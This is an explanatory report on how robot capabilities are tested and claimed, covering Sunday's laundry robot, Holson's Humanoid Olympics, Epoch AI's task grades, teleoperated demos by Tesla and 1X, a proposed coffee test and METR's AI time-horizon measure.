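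Outsiders can already check some of the grading. Sunday has released every video from the July evaluation, so a skeptical viewer could grade the folds again, although it may be hard to judge two inches from a video. The videos can't show whether the company left out any attempts. Sunday also filmed a person and Memo folding matching garments side by side and judged the results to be similar. It would be more convincing to have people grade photographs of human and robot folds without knowing which were which.

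An independent tester could draw homes at random from a town, pay the residents to take part, and record the homes where the robot could not work at all. In each home, the tester would give Memo a load straight from the dryer, including the socks and towels. The tester could score items outside the declared scope separately, which would be fair to Sunday and still let families see how much of the basket they would have to fold themselves. The software would stay the same throughout, and the tester would publish the results for each home.

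At July's speed, folding 15 garments in each of 50 homes would take about 29 hours, less than half the estimated folding time in the autumn trial. If Memo had no serious trouble in any of the 50, the tester could be 95% confident that it would have serious trouble in fewer than 6% of homes in that town.

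## Two task lists: the Humanoid Olympic Games and Epoch AI's assessment

Sunday chose the task on which it tested Memo, but other people have published lists of tasks for any company's robot to attempt. Two of these lists use very different standards for success. The roboticist Benjie Holson gives a medal to the first robot that does a chore on video, even if it succeeds only once. In their assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain grade how close robots are to doing each task in ordinary use. A company can therefore win gold for a task that robots are still far from doing reliably.

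### Holson's 15 chores

Holson published his "Humanoid Olympic Games" in September 2025. The World Humanoid Robot Games had disappointed him, because he thought people wanted robots to do their chores rather than box. He set three tasks in each of five events and filmed himself doing them, which gave him a human completion time for each task.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Enter through a push door with a round knob | Enter through a self-closing push door with a lever handle | Enter through a self-closing pull door with a lever handle |
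| Laundry | Fold a T-shirt that starts inside out | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt after fixing an inside-out sleeve, and fasten a button |
| Tool use | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Open a lock with a key from a keyring |
| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of matching socks | Use a dog waste bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan in a sink |

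To win, a team had to send Holson an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the task autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took. It could have wheels, but a single-purpose machine such as an industrial orange peeler didn't qualify. After the first winner, another robot could still earn a medal by being at least 25% faster. The rules also covered the start and end of each task, but they set no minimum success rate and didn't require a robot to repeat the task with a different sock, lock or pan.

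The time limit excluded Holson's own earlier work. He had programmed a robot to get through a self-closing pull door, but it took over four minutes and needed a special doorstop.

Holson picked tasks that robots of the time did badly. Most of these robots learned from teleoperation, in which the operator usually couldn't feel how hard the robot was pushing and could do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. The robots had almost no sense of touch, and Holson guessed from videos that they were accurate to between one and three centimetres. These limits matter little for folding a T-shirt, but he expected them to matter a great deal for spreading peanut butter or turning a key. A robot would probably need better hands or sensors to win those medals.

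Holson told Scientific American that he had aimed for robots to win some bronze medals in the first month or two, and silver and gold over the next six months. He said the hardest tasks might take a year to a year and a half. In his original post he was more pessimistic about the dress shirt, putting it 3 to 10 years away because buttons are difficult and few strong robot hands would fit inside a sleeve. The first medal was for getting through a door with a round knob, which he had expected a robot to do by December. IHMC Robotics did it in October, in 18 seconds.

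### Physical Intelligence's attempt

In December 2025 Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had completed ten of the tasks. They went through the self-closing pull door, folded the inside-out T-shirt, turned the sock, used the dog waste bag, and completed all three tool tasks and all three wet tasks. This gave the company gold in doors, tool use and wet work, and silver in laundry and fingertips. It had fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 for the tasks, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. Harvey (2025) reports in *The Robot Olympics Are Here* that the company said the robots were autonomous in all the videos.

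Physical Intelligence acknowledged that the robots were not reliable. The average success rate was 52% and the average task progress was 72%. If each success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts averaged about 42%.

A robot with a 52% success rate can still win medals, because it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

For comparison, the company fine-tuned a vision-language model that had no pre-training on robots. It never completed a task, and its average task progress was 9%. A few hours of demonstrations were evidently not enough for a model that had never controlled a robot. The experiment does not show whether a thousand hours per task would have been enough, but collecting that much data for every chore would be impractical.

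Physical Intelligence departed from Holson's rules in several ways:

- **Fixed arms.** It used robots without a mobile base for some tasks. Holson had intended the tasks for mobile robots, but he was unsure whether to insist on this and polled his readers. The company argues that a base would not make these tasks any harder. That seems right for a sandwich and less certain for scrubbing, since a wheeled base can shift when the arms push.
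- **The key.** Under Holson's rules, someone drops a keyring with at least two keys into the robot's hand, and the robot has to line up the correct one without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table.
- **The orange.** The company's gripper could not peel an orange, so the robot used a metal tool. Physical Intelligence called this a rule violation and did not count it as a success.

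Koetsier, in *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports. Here’s Why*, adds that the company used a wooden block in place of dog mess. He calls this a shortcut, but Holson's rules specifically allowed a substitute. The company didn't attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. That number almost certainly includes the orange, because the company showed ten tasks that it counted and one that it didn't. Holson's follow-up post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, supports a total of ten. It lists three tasks that nobody had yet claimed: the silver-medal door, the dress shirt and the orange without a tool. Of the other 12, IHMC had won the round-knob door and Sunday had won the sock rolling, which leaves ten for Physical Intelligence.

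The results also suggest that a medal's color is a poor guide to difficulty. A robot had won gold for the self-closing pull door while the supposedly easier push door was still unclaimed. Physical Intelligence thinks the silver-medal sandwich is harder than the gold-medal key, because the robot has to scoop and spread peanut butter with the right force. Counting golds or adding up medal points would therefore be a bad way to compare two robots.

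### What Holson had underestimated

Robots won nearly all the medals within three months, about 15 months sooner than Holson expected. He had assumed that peanut butter and window cleaning would need force feedback, that keys and socks would need a hand with many fingers, and that a robot would need waterproofing to clean its own gripper. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, as quoted in the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Physical Intelligence used only cameras and simple pincers.

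Holson's explanation is that a camera on the wrist can partly replace a sense of touch. When the robot presses a knife into bread, the camera films the blade bending and the bread squashing, and the model can learn to judge the force from the footage. Scientific American reports that Physical Intelligence and Sunday have bet on this approach. The robotics company Figure instead combines cameras in the robot's palms with touch sensors in its Helix 02 system, which carried out 61 actions in one four-minute run while walking around a room. Cameras are enough for more chores than Holson thought, but it is too early to conclude that robots can do without touch.

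This is arguably the most valuable result of the contest. Even one success can disprove a claim that a certain kind of robot can't do a task, as when a robot without force sensors made a sandwich.

Holson also shortened his forecast for home robots, from at least 15 years to at least six. He still expects a long wait because a robot that has learned a task might fail on a different table, under different lighting or with a different sock. He thinks each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data. He compares home robots to Waymo's self-driving cars, which were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

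### A harder round, and a challenger

Holson then set 15 new tasks. Some require quick movements, which none of the first 15 did. A robot has to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, drive a nail flush with a hammer, or wind up a yo-yo and throw it. Others combine fine finger control with reading, such as turning to page 67 of a paperback the robot is holding, or sorting a poker hand without showing the cards to an opponent. The longest is probably putting on a duvet cover, for which the robot gets 46 minutes because the limit is still ten times Holson's own time.

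Holson also tightened the standard for cleaning after commenters complained that robots in the videos waved a sponge around without cleaning much. The new list requires the robot to clean up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. He loosened the filming rules because companies kept speeding up their videos despite his requests. He still bans cuts, but anyone checking the time limit now has to know the playback speed.

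Some evidence suggests that the new tasks are hard. According to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026), humanoids broke records in events such as sprints but struggled with practical jobs such as hammering nails. The nail task is much the same as Holson's, although those robots were not competing under his rules.

GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported on 10 April that a Chinese company, Star Motion Era (星动纪元), had beaten Physical Intelligence at three tasks on the first list. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, the company's robot opened the lock in 49 seconds, against 66 for Physical Intelligence, a margin that only just meets Holson's requirement that a challenger be 25% faster. It turned the sock in 64 seconds, about 30% faster, after training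 on 120 examples instead of 176.

The orange is the most interesting of the three. Star Motion Era's robot peeled it in 1 minute 47 seconds without a tool. If Holson, who awards the medals, accepts this result, only the dress shirt and the silver-medal door remain from his list of unclaimed tasks, apart from a stricter version of the key task. Neither report mentions a ruling from him. Neither gives a success rate, though his rules don't require one.

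### Epoch AI's five stages

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain took almost the opposite approach. They started with 14 tasks, wrote a definition of each, and looked for whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape. They then considered how reliable and fast it was, what it cost to run, and how well the ability transferred, meaning whether it carried over to new objects and places. From this they assigned each task to one of five stages:

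1. **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities are unproven even in controlled settings.
2. **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
4. **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of operations.
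5. **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, have proven their economic value, and meet the field's standards of safety and quality.

The table gives shortened definitions and the grades.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Connect PC cables | Attach at least three types of cable in a standard desktop case; the computer must then start | Significant limits in lab |
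| Assemble IKEA furniture | Build a model it has not trained on, in at most four times human time | Early research stage |
| Insert small objects | Put a new key, straw or card into its receptacle | Significant limits in lab |
| Sort packages | Handle boxes, padded envelopes and plastic bags well enough to replace a worker | Validated in lab |
| Pick varied items | Move items of very different weight and fragility with over 99% reliability | Production deployment |
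| Cook simple meals | Make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and learn similar recipes from under ten demonstrations | Early research stage |
| Water plants | Use an ordinary watering can on plants and pots of new shapes and sizes | Significant limits in lab |
| Clean a kitchen | Load and start the dishwasher, clean and store other items, and clear debris from surfaces | Significant limits in lab |
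| Take out the trash | Remove the bag, close it and carry it to an outdoor bin | Significant limits in lab |
| Fold basic laundry | Fold common items to a satisfactory standard, in at most ten times human time | Validated in lab |
| Tidy a bedroom | Put loose items away and make the bed | Validated in lab |
| Transport a person indoors | Take someone between floors of a large building | Pilot deployment |
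| Deliver food | Carry an order at least 500 metres through public streets or airspace | Pilot deployment |
| Work underwater | Inspect or monitor at a depth of at least 50 metres | Production deployment |

None of the six household tasks got beyond the laboratory stages, while all three navigation tasks did. Rivière and Denain attribute this difference mostly to how much error each task tolerates. For example, an error of ten centimetres is acceptable when a robot crosses a room, but would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

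The grades rest on much more than a single success. Figure's robot, for example, sorted packages for an hour of uncut video with about 95% reliability, at roughly a quarter of a human worker's speed. Rivière and Denain thought this was good enough to begin small-scale real-world use, but they knew of no actual deployment, so they graded the task "validated in lab".

The stages have no numerical boundaries, however, and some of the grades are hard to reconcile. Kitchen cleaning stayed at the second stage partly because no single robot had done all three parts. Transporting a person through a building is at the fourth stage, even though no single robot had shown every ability needed, because autonomous wheelchairs at an airport and delivery robots in hospitals already cover most of the task. Real-world use seems to have counted for more than completing the whole task. That is defensible, but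 it means a task can reach "pilot deployment" before any robot has done it from start to finish.

### Why laundry is two stages ahead of cooking

Part of the gap comes from what robots had done. For laundry, Rivière and Denain could point to Physical Intelligence's robot folding laundry in a new home and Dyna's robots folding towels commercially. They still graded the task "validated in lab" because no company was yet selling a robot that folded the full range of everyday clothes.

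The evidence for cooking was much weaker. Zippy, a system of robotic arms, cooks meat at about 60% of human speed for professional chefs, including one with two Michelin stars. But in its demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Other robots had made an omelet, cooked shrimp in a pan or spread peanut butter for a sandwich. Apart from specialized machines such as the Thermomix, no robot had made pasta or a salad. The sandwich took only about 2.5 times as long as a person would need, so speed wasn't the problem.

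The rest of the gap comes from how the tasks are defined. A cooking robot that has learned spaghetti bolognese must be able to learn carbonara from fewer than ten demonstrations, while the laundry task has no such requirement. Epoch AI acknowledges that its cooking task sets a higher bar than furniture assembly, which is at the same stage. If the cooking task had required only one practiced sandwich, it would probably have been a stage higher.

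A demanding definition makes sense for cooking, because a household would soon tire of a robot that could make only three dishes. It is also easier to apply than the forecasting question about a "competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen", since it names the dishes and limits the demonstrations. Even with equally demanding definitions, cooking would be harder than laundry, because a robot can refold a crooked shirt but can't reverse overcooking, and a mistake with a hot pan may hurt someone.

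### The missing evidence on transfer

Rivière and Denain's main finding is that companies rarely demonstrate transfer. Most of the robots they reviewed had been fine-tuned for one task in one setting. They advise readers not to assume transfer that a company has not explicitly shown.

Laundry and bedroom tidying were the exceptions among the household tasks. Physical Intelligence trained its earlier model π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, then tested it on tidying homes outside that data. It performed nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes, although it often needed more than one try.

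Conditions can also change within the same kitchen. The dishwasher may be nearly empty one day and nearly full the next, and the food on the plates may be fresh or dried on. Rivière and Denain suspect that such differences are harder for a robot than a change of location, and they found no tests of them. A robot could therefore pass a test with clean cups in an unseen home and still fail in a familiar kitchen with a nearly full dishwasher and dried-on food.

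Warehouse picking needs little transfer, but household tasks and most precision work need a lot. Skild AI showed a robot putting a pair of AirPods into their case, but it is hard to think of a use for a robot that can do this with only one model of earphone. If a factory needed that single movement, a purpose-built machine would do it better.

### Grades that later evidence would change

Laundry has the best case for a higher grade, because robots folding it in a limited number of real households fit the definition of "pilot deployment" well. On 24 February 2026, two weeks after Rivière and Denain published their grades, Physical Intelligence released an account of its work with Weave Robotics, which said it was shipping robots to new customers every week. Adding Weave's data to the pre-training had halved interventions per load. Sunday's trial in 20 homes followed in the autumn.

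There are two objections to moving laundry out of the laboratory stages. Rivière and Denain's definition includes sheets, which Sunday did not test, and it allows the robot at most ten times as long as a person takes. Memo's July median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment meets that limit only if a person needs at least 13 seconds. Neither objection seems strong enough, given how Rivière and Denain treated indoor transport.

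Cooking would probably keep its grade. Tau Robotics' robot made a whole dish, a burger, so robots have now shown more than fragments of cooking. But a video of one burger doesn't show whether the robot could learn a second recipe from a few demonstrations, which the definition requires and no robot had attempted by February.

Kitchen cleaning may be close to earning a higher grade. Physical Intelligence announced in March that it had given its models a memory that allows tasks longer than ten minutes. A robot needs something like this to clean a whole kitchen, because it has to remember, for example, which counters it has already wiped. Tau's humanoid also cleaned up after cooking. To justify the higher grade, though, a robot would have to handle the dishwasher, the storage and the surfaces in one run, and do so fairly consistently.

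### The same key on both lists

Physical Intelligence's robot opened a lockbox and a door with a key, which counts as a gold medal on Holson's list. Rivière and Denain looked at the same demonstrations and quote Holson on how difficult the skill is without force sensing, but they still rate inserting small objects as "significant limits in lab".

They do so mainly because their definition requires new objects. A robot has to open a lock with a key that differs from the ones it trained on, and Physical Intelligence did not show this. In the videos, the robot turns the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. It also took about five times as long as a person.

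The grade applies to a whole family of tasks, and other robots attempting them had similar problems. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe and reached a 70% success rate. With messier starting positions, it used 3,000 demonstrations and reached only 40%. ByteDance's robot threaded laces through eyelets 83% of the time, but the company did not show it working on other shoes.

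Star Motion Era's faster time would not change the grade either. Its robot coped with strong glare on the lock, which is some evidence of robustness, but Machine Heart does not describe it opening an unfamiliar lock.

Holson's medal for a stricter version of the key task is still unclaimed. Someone drops the key into one of the robot's hands, and the robot has to open the door with that hand alone. A team could win the medal with a more dexterous hand and months of practice on one door. Rivière and Denain would let the robot use both hands, but to earn a higher grade from them, it would have to open locks it had never practiced on.

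## How milestones are claimed early or redefined

Rivière and Denain gave Physical Intelligence's robot little credit for using a key because it had probably learned those particular locks. Most people who watch a robot video never check such details, so a company can get credit for a milestone its robot has not reached. Critics also sometimes decide, after a robot reaches a milestone, that the task never mattered.

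### The shirt that Optimus did not fold alone

In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, taking a T-shirt out of a basket and folding it neatly. Within about three minutes, a viewer pointed out that a glove used to control the robot was visible at the edge of the frame. Musk posted a correction about 20 minutes later, according to New Atlas' *Busted*.

Musk wrote in the correction, quoted in IoT World Today's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Optimus Folds Laundry in New Video*, that Optimus "cannot yet do this autonomously". He added that it certainly would one day, without needing a fixed table and a box with only one shirt in it, so he was also admitting that Tesla had prepared the setting and limited the task to a single shirt. The video was still evidence that the robot's arms and hands could fold a shirt if a person made the decisions, but as New Atlas argued,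 that was not the hard part.

Tesla used operators again at its robotaxi event later in 2024, where Optimus robots served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely. Tesla did not advertise this, though guests heard at least one robot say that a human was assisting it.

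Some of Tesla's videos have been better labeled. In one, the company put "Autonomous" on screen whenever Optimus acted alone and stated how much it had sped up the footage. heise objected that the fast playback still made the robot look quicker than it was. In May 2025 Tesla showed Optimus vacuuming, sweeping, stirring a pot and taking out the trash without remote control, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Shows Off New Optimus Robot Skills Learned from Human Videos* (2025). "Taking out the trash" was a generous description, since Rivière and Denain note that Optimus picked up a bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin, but did not take the bag out of an indoor bin, close it or carry it anywhere.

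Those chores did not include folding a shirt, and as of early December 2026 Tesla does not appear to have shown Optimus doing it alone. In October Musk promised that a video of the robot doing tasks nobody had pre-programmed would come within a month or two. He also complained that many humanoid demonstrations are scripted, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). On 19 November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that he was promising a realistic demonstration within two months, which moved the latest date from December to January.

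### The operator behind Neo

The company 1X began taking orders for its home robot Neo in October 2025, and Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal spent a day with it. According to the Russian magazine Computerra, the robot fetched water from the fridge, put forks in the dishwasher, wiped a table and folded her sweater. An operator in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it, and Fortune (2025) reports that none of the chores in the test were autonomous. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her report that the folding took two minutes and that Neo nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher.

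1X disclosed far more than Tesla had in 2024. It offered buyers an "Expert Mode" from the start and told them that an employee might look through the robot's cameras. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives laundry as the example of a job for this mode. But 1X says the expert can "remotely supervise" the robot, which understates the role of a person controlling its arms. The launch video had nearly 30 million views by X's count, according to Gizmodo, and many of those viewers probably never read about the operator.

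Daring Fireball called Neo a scam. That seems too harsh, because 1X had disclosed its use of remote operators, and recordings of teleoperation are a normal source of training data. The site's narrower prediction, that 1X would not achieve any practical degree of autonomy with this product, is still fair to test.

1X has since made much bigger claims. It released a model that generates a video of what the robot should do next and converts it into movements. 1X researcher Daniel Ho told The Robot Report that the model could turn "any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action", even with unfamiliar tasks and objects. Taken literally, that would include laundry, for which 1X offers Expert Mode. In July, Vargas (2026) described new touch-sensitive hands for Neo in *Home robots can already walk*, but wrote that the robot still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores. In December, DeGeurin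 still described a person controlling Neo's laundry work.

A robot's speed does not show whether a person is controlling it. Neo took two minutes to fold Stern's sweater while a person controlled it, and Memo took a median of 2 minutes 15 seconds to fold a T-shirt on its own.

### How a claim outgrows the evidence

A company can overstate a milestone by reporting one success as an ability, so that "the robot folded a shirt" becomes "the robot folds shirts". This takes no hidden operator or false statement. Physical Intelligence disclosed that its robots succeeded only 52% of the time on Holson's tasks, but nobody could have worked that out from the winning videos. Sunday compares demonstrations to the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted 12 seconds and came 11 years before the first scheduled airline. The comparison is a good one because the flight proved that powered flight was possible.

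A heavily edited video may not show a robot completing its task even once. In NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti observes that almost every shot in a Tesla video lasted two or three seconds. He suspects that a robot does a task badly when no single shot covers the whole task. Scientific papers in his field require uncut footage.

The task can also become narrower while the headline stays the same. Sunday openly left socks and underwear out of its laundry evaluation, but few people who repeat the 99.1% figure will mention the exclusions. Some of the overstatement therefore comes from journalists and readers who drop conditions the company published.

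Training on the test task is harder to spot, because the robot does the task without human help. Someone who watches a robot open one lock with a key will usually assume it could open others.

Developers can also make the task easier by preparing the setting. The builders of the Beijing café robot fixed the position of everything it needed. The assistance was less obvious when a robot at Berkeley helped assemble a simple IKEA shelf. Rivière and Denain noticed that the last plank had purpose-built handles and that a person did all the screwing, so the person and the robot should share credit for assembling the shelf.

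Human help is easiest to leave out of a milestone claim when it comes before filming starts or only occasionally. π0.7 needed no fine-tuning to operate kitchen appliances, but a person talked it through the job. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for over six months, but according to Rivière and Denain, the company notes that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

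Finally, readers can mistake one measure for another. Memo worked without remote control 99.8% of the time, but a careless reader might think it folded 99.8% of the clothes properly. This mistake is most likely when the two percentages are close, since the reader then has no reason to suspect that they measure different things.

### When critics raise the bar

People also make the opposite mistake, which AI researchers have complained about for decades and call the AI effect. Once a machine can do something, people stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, describes a chorus of critics who responded to each success, such as a program that played good checkers, by saying that it was not thinking. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the rule that AI is whatever hasn't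 been done yet. Tesler later said that he had defined intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet. Under either version, no machine could pass a test of intelligence, because the test would stop counting once a machine passed it.

However, a critic who changes their mind after a machine passes a test may have learned something. Hofstadter predicted in the same book that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, with interests besides chess. After Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he had been wrong to think that chess required thought. Contrary to his prediction, Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, so he had good evidence that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. His reversal can look like moving the goalposts, but he did not deny that the machine played superb chess.

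A critic moves the goalposts by refusing to credit a result they had agreed to credit, without any new fact about how the machine achieved it. A critic who concludes that the test measured the wrong thing needs a fact of this kind, for example that the robot used a shortcut or fails at closely related tasks. The objection is also more credible if the critic raised it before any robot passed.

Holson handled this well when robots without a sense of touch won his medals. He admitted to Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. He let the medals stand and gave up only the idea that making a sandwich required touch.

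The coffee test will probably cause the same argument. Goertzel and Wigmore's reasoning in 2011 already implied that the first robot to pass would probably be a specialized one, so anyone who criticizes the first pass for that reason will be repeating an old objection. But someone who accepts the popular wording today and later complains that a pod machine is too easy will be changing the test, because that wording allows any coffee machine.

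Early claims make people quicker to dismiss real progress. In December 2025 an Optimus robot handing out water in Miami raised both hands to its head and fell backward, and some viewers guessed that its operator had just taken off a headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that nobody outside Tesla knows what happened, and Musk had said that the robot's martial arts displays two months earlier were not teleoperated. But the guess was natural after the glove and the robotaxi event. If Tesla releases a video of Optimus folding a shirt without an operator, the company will have to work harder than most to convince people.

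### How much a pass is worth

A pass on a flawed test is still evidence of general ability as long as a generally capable robot is more likely to pass than a narrow one, which is nearly always true. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that AI models' scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. If robots' results on different tasks are even slightly correlated, a pass deserves some weight.

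Passing a milestone test is weaker evidence of general ability when developers train robots for that test. Suppose one household robot in ten is generally capable and has an 80% chance of passing the coffee test, while the rest are narrow robots with a 5% chance. A robot that passes then has a 64% chance of being generally capable. If companies train narrow robots on coffee until half of them can pass, that chance falls to 15%, about five percentage points higher than before the test. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a test can lose most of its value as evidence even if its wording stays the same.

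Epoch AI uses "benchmaxxing" for an extreme form of this, in which developers chase high scores while their models lag at the abilities the benchmark is meant to measure. Benchmaxxing used to be rare in robotics, partly because no benchmark was famous enough to be worth gaming. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* argues that this seems to have changed with RoboArena.

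For robots, the reply is currently the stronger argument, because developers fine-tune most of them on the task they demonstrate. But it only weakens the inference that a robot that can do one chore can do others. Sunday worked hard on laundry in particular, but Memo's 778 folded garments are still excellent evidence that the robot can fold laundry.

Sunday also predicts that each task it solves will make the next one easier, because the data and methods carry over. If Memo reaches a similar success rate at making coffee with much less new data and work than laundry took, the laundry result will look like an early sign of general ability, but if coffee takes as much effort, laundry was mostly a separate skill.

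### A stricter coffee test

The following wording for the coffee test closes these gaps:

An independent tester picks 20 homes at random from households that have agreed to take part. The developers have not visited or mapped these homes or collected data in them, and they use one robot design and one software version throughout. In each home, the robot starts at the front door and the resident asks once for a cup of coffee. After that, nobody helps the robot by hand, by remote control or by talking to it. It has 30 minutes to find the kitchen and make a cup that the resident is willing to drink, using the resident's own machine, coffee and mug from their usual places, without breaking anything or leaving a spill. The robot gets one attempt per home and passes if it succeeds in at least 18 of the 20. Any home where it could not start counts as a failure. In every home, the tester then asks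 for another simple kitchen task, from a list that the developers have not seen, and reports those results separately. The tester publishes uncut video of every attempt.

The extra kitchen task doesn't affect whether the robot passes. Developers may train the robot to make coffee as much as they like, but its results on the extra task will show how far its ability extends beyond making coffee.

The test is so strict that a robot that can make coffee in 90% of homes has only a 68% chance of passing, though most people would call that robot a success. Lowering the pass mark would let more weak robots pass, and even 18 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% in similar homes. The only way to reduce both kinds of error is to test in more homes.

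At one home a day, the test would take four working weeks, and the developers could not fix a fault they noticed on the second day until the test was over. itcanthink, in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, recommends tournaments, which need fewer evaluations because they only compare one model with another. But a tournament ranks robots without showing whether the winner can make coffee in a stranger's home.

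Hall wanted the robot to be able to ask the householder questions, as a polite guest would. This wording forbids that, because testers would struggle to tell a fair question from a request for coaching, so the robot has to search for the mugs without asking. The first pass would also come later, perhaps by years, since few small laboratories could afford to enter.

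## METR's time horizon and its use outside software

A milestone test gives only a pass or a fail. If the pass mark were 18 homes, a robot that made coffee in 17 would get the same result as one that made it in none. The evaluator METR instead measures software agents on a scale. It gives each AI a large set of tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours, and works out the task length, in human time, at which the AI fails half the time. That length is the AI's time horizon. It is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AIs, which is broadly true of software tasks, but METR has found fields where it isn't.

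### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks but kept the method, which has four steps:

1. METR writes self-contained tasks, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. The set had 228 tasks in early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
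2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's human time.
3. The AI attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the AI's success rate at different human times and finds where it crosses 50%.

If two people take 20 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is 40 minutes (the square root of 20 × 80) and the ordinary average is 50. The geometric mean suits a scale on which every doubling counts as one step, and a single slow worker raises it less than they raise the ordinary average. Thomas Kwa wrote in January 2026 that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

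The curve comes from a standard statistical method, logistic regression. If *p* is the AI's chance of success and *t* is the task's human time, METR assumes that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which are zero when success and failure are equally likely. A more capable AI has a higher *a*. The slope, *b*, is how much the log-odds fall whenever the human time doubles.

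Suppose there are ten tasks at each of five lengths, and an AI attempts each task six times, with these invented results:

| Human time (minutes) | log₂ of human time | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 55 | 92% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 46 | 77% | 1.2 |
| 32 | 5 | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| 128 | 7 | 14 | 23% | −1.2 |
| 512 | 9 | 5 | 8% | −2.4 |

The log-odds fall by about 1.2 each time the human time quadruples. Quadrupling is two doublings, so *b* is 0.6. At 32 minutes, log₂(*t*) is 5 and the log-odds are zero, so *a* is 5 × 0.6, or 3. The 50% time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*), which is 2⁵, or 32 minutes.

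The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The log-odds of an 80% chance are ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((3 − 1.39)/0.6), about six and a half minutes. For 99%, the formula gives about ten seconds, but that is far below the shortest task in the example, so it is unreliable. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of human completion times, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, no AI could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

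METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of 32 minutes doesn't mean that the AI works for 32 minutes. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the AI doesn't have a 50% chance on every 32-minute task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

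The 50% in METR's time horizon mostly describes differences between tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an AI's runs at a given task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the type of curve METR uses would predict about 60%. Repeating a task therefore provides much less information than adding a new one.

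### Software horizons since 2019

A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later title of METR's original paper, puts GPT-2's time horizon at two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 50 minutes. This is a 1,500-fold increase between 2019 and early 2025, or about ten and a half doublings, at a rate of one roughly every seven months.

Progress has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

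METR's earlier set had too few long tasks to measure the best AIs well, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours with that set were unreliable. Timing a long task takes days of a professional's work, and the professional may still fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that people had completed timed attempts at only five of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR used estimates for the rest.

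Individual horizons are also quite imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

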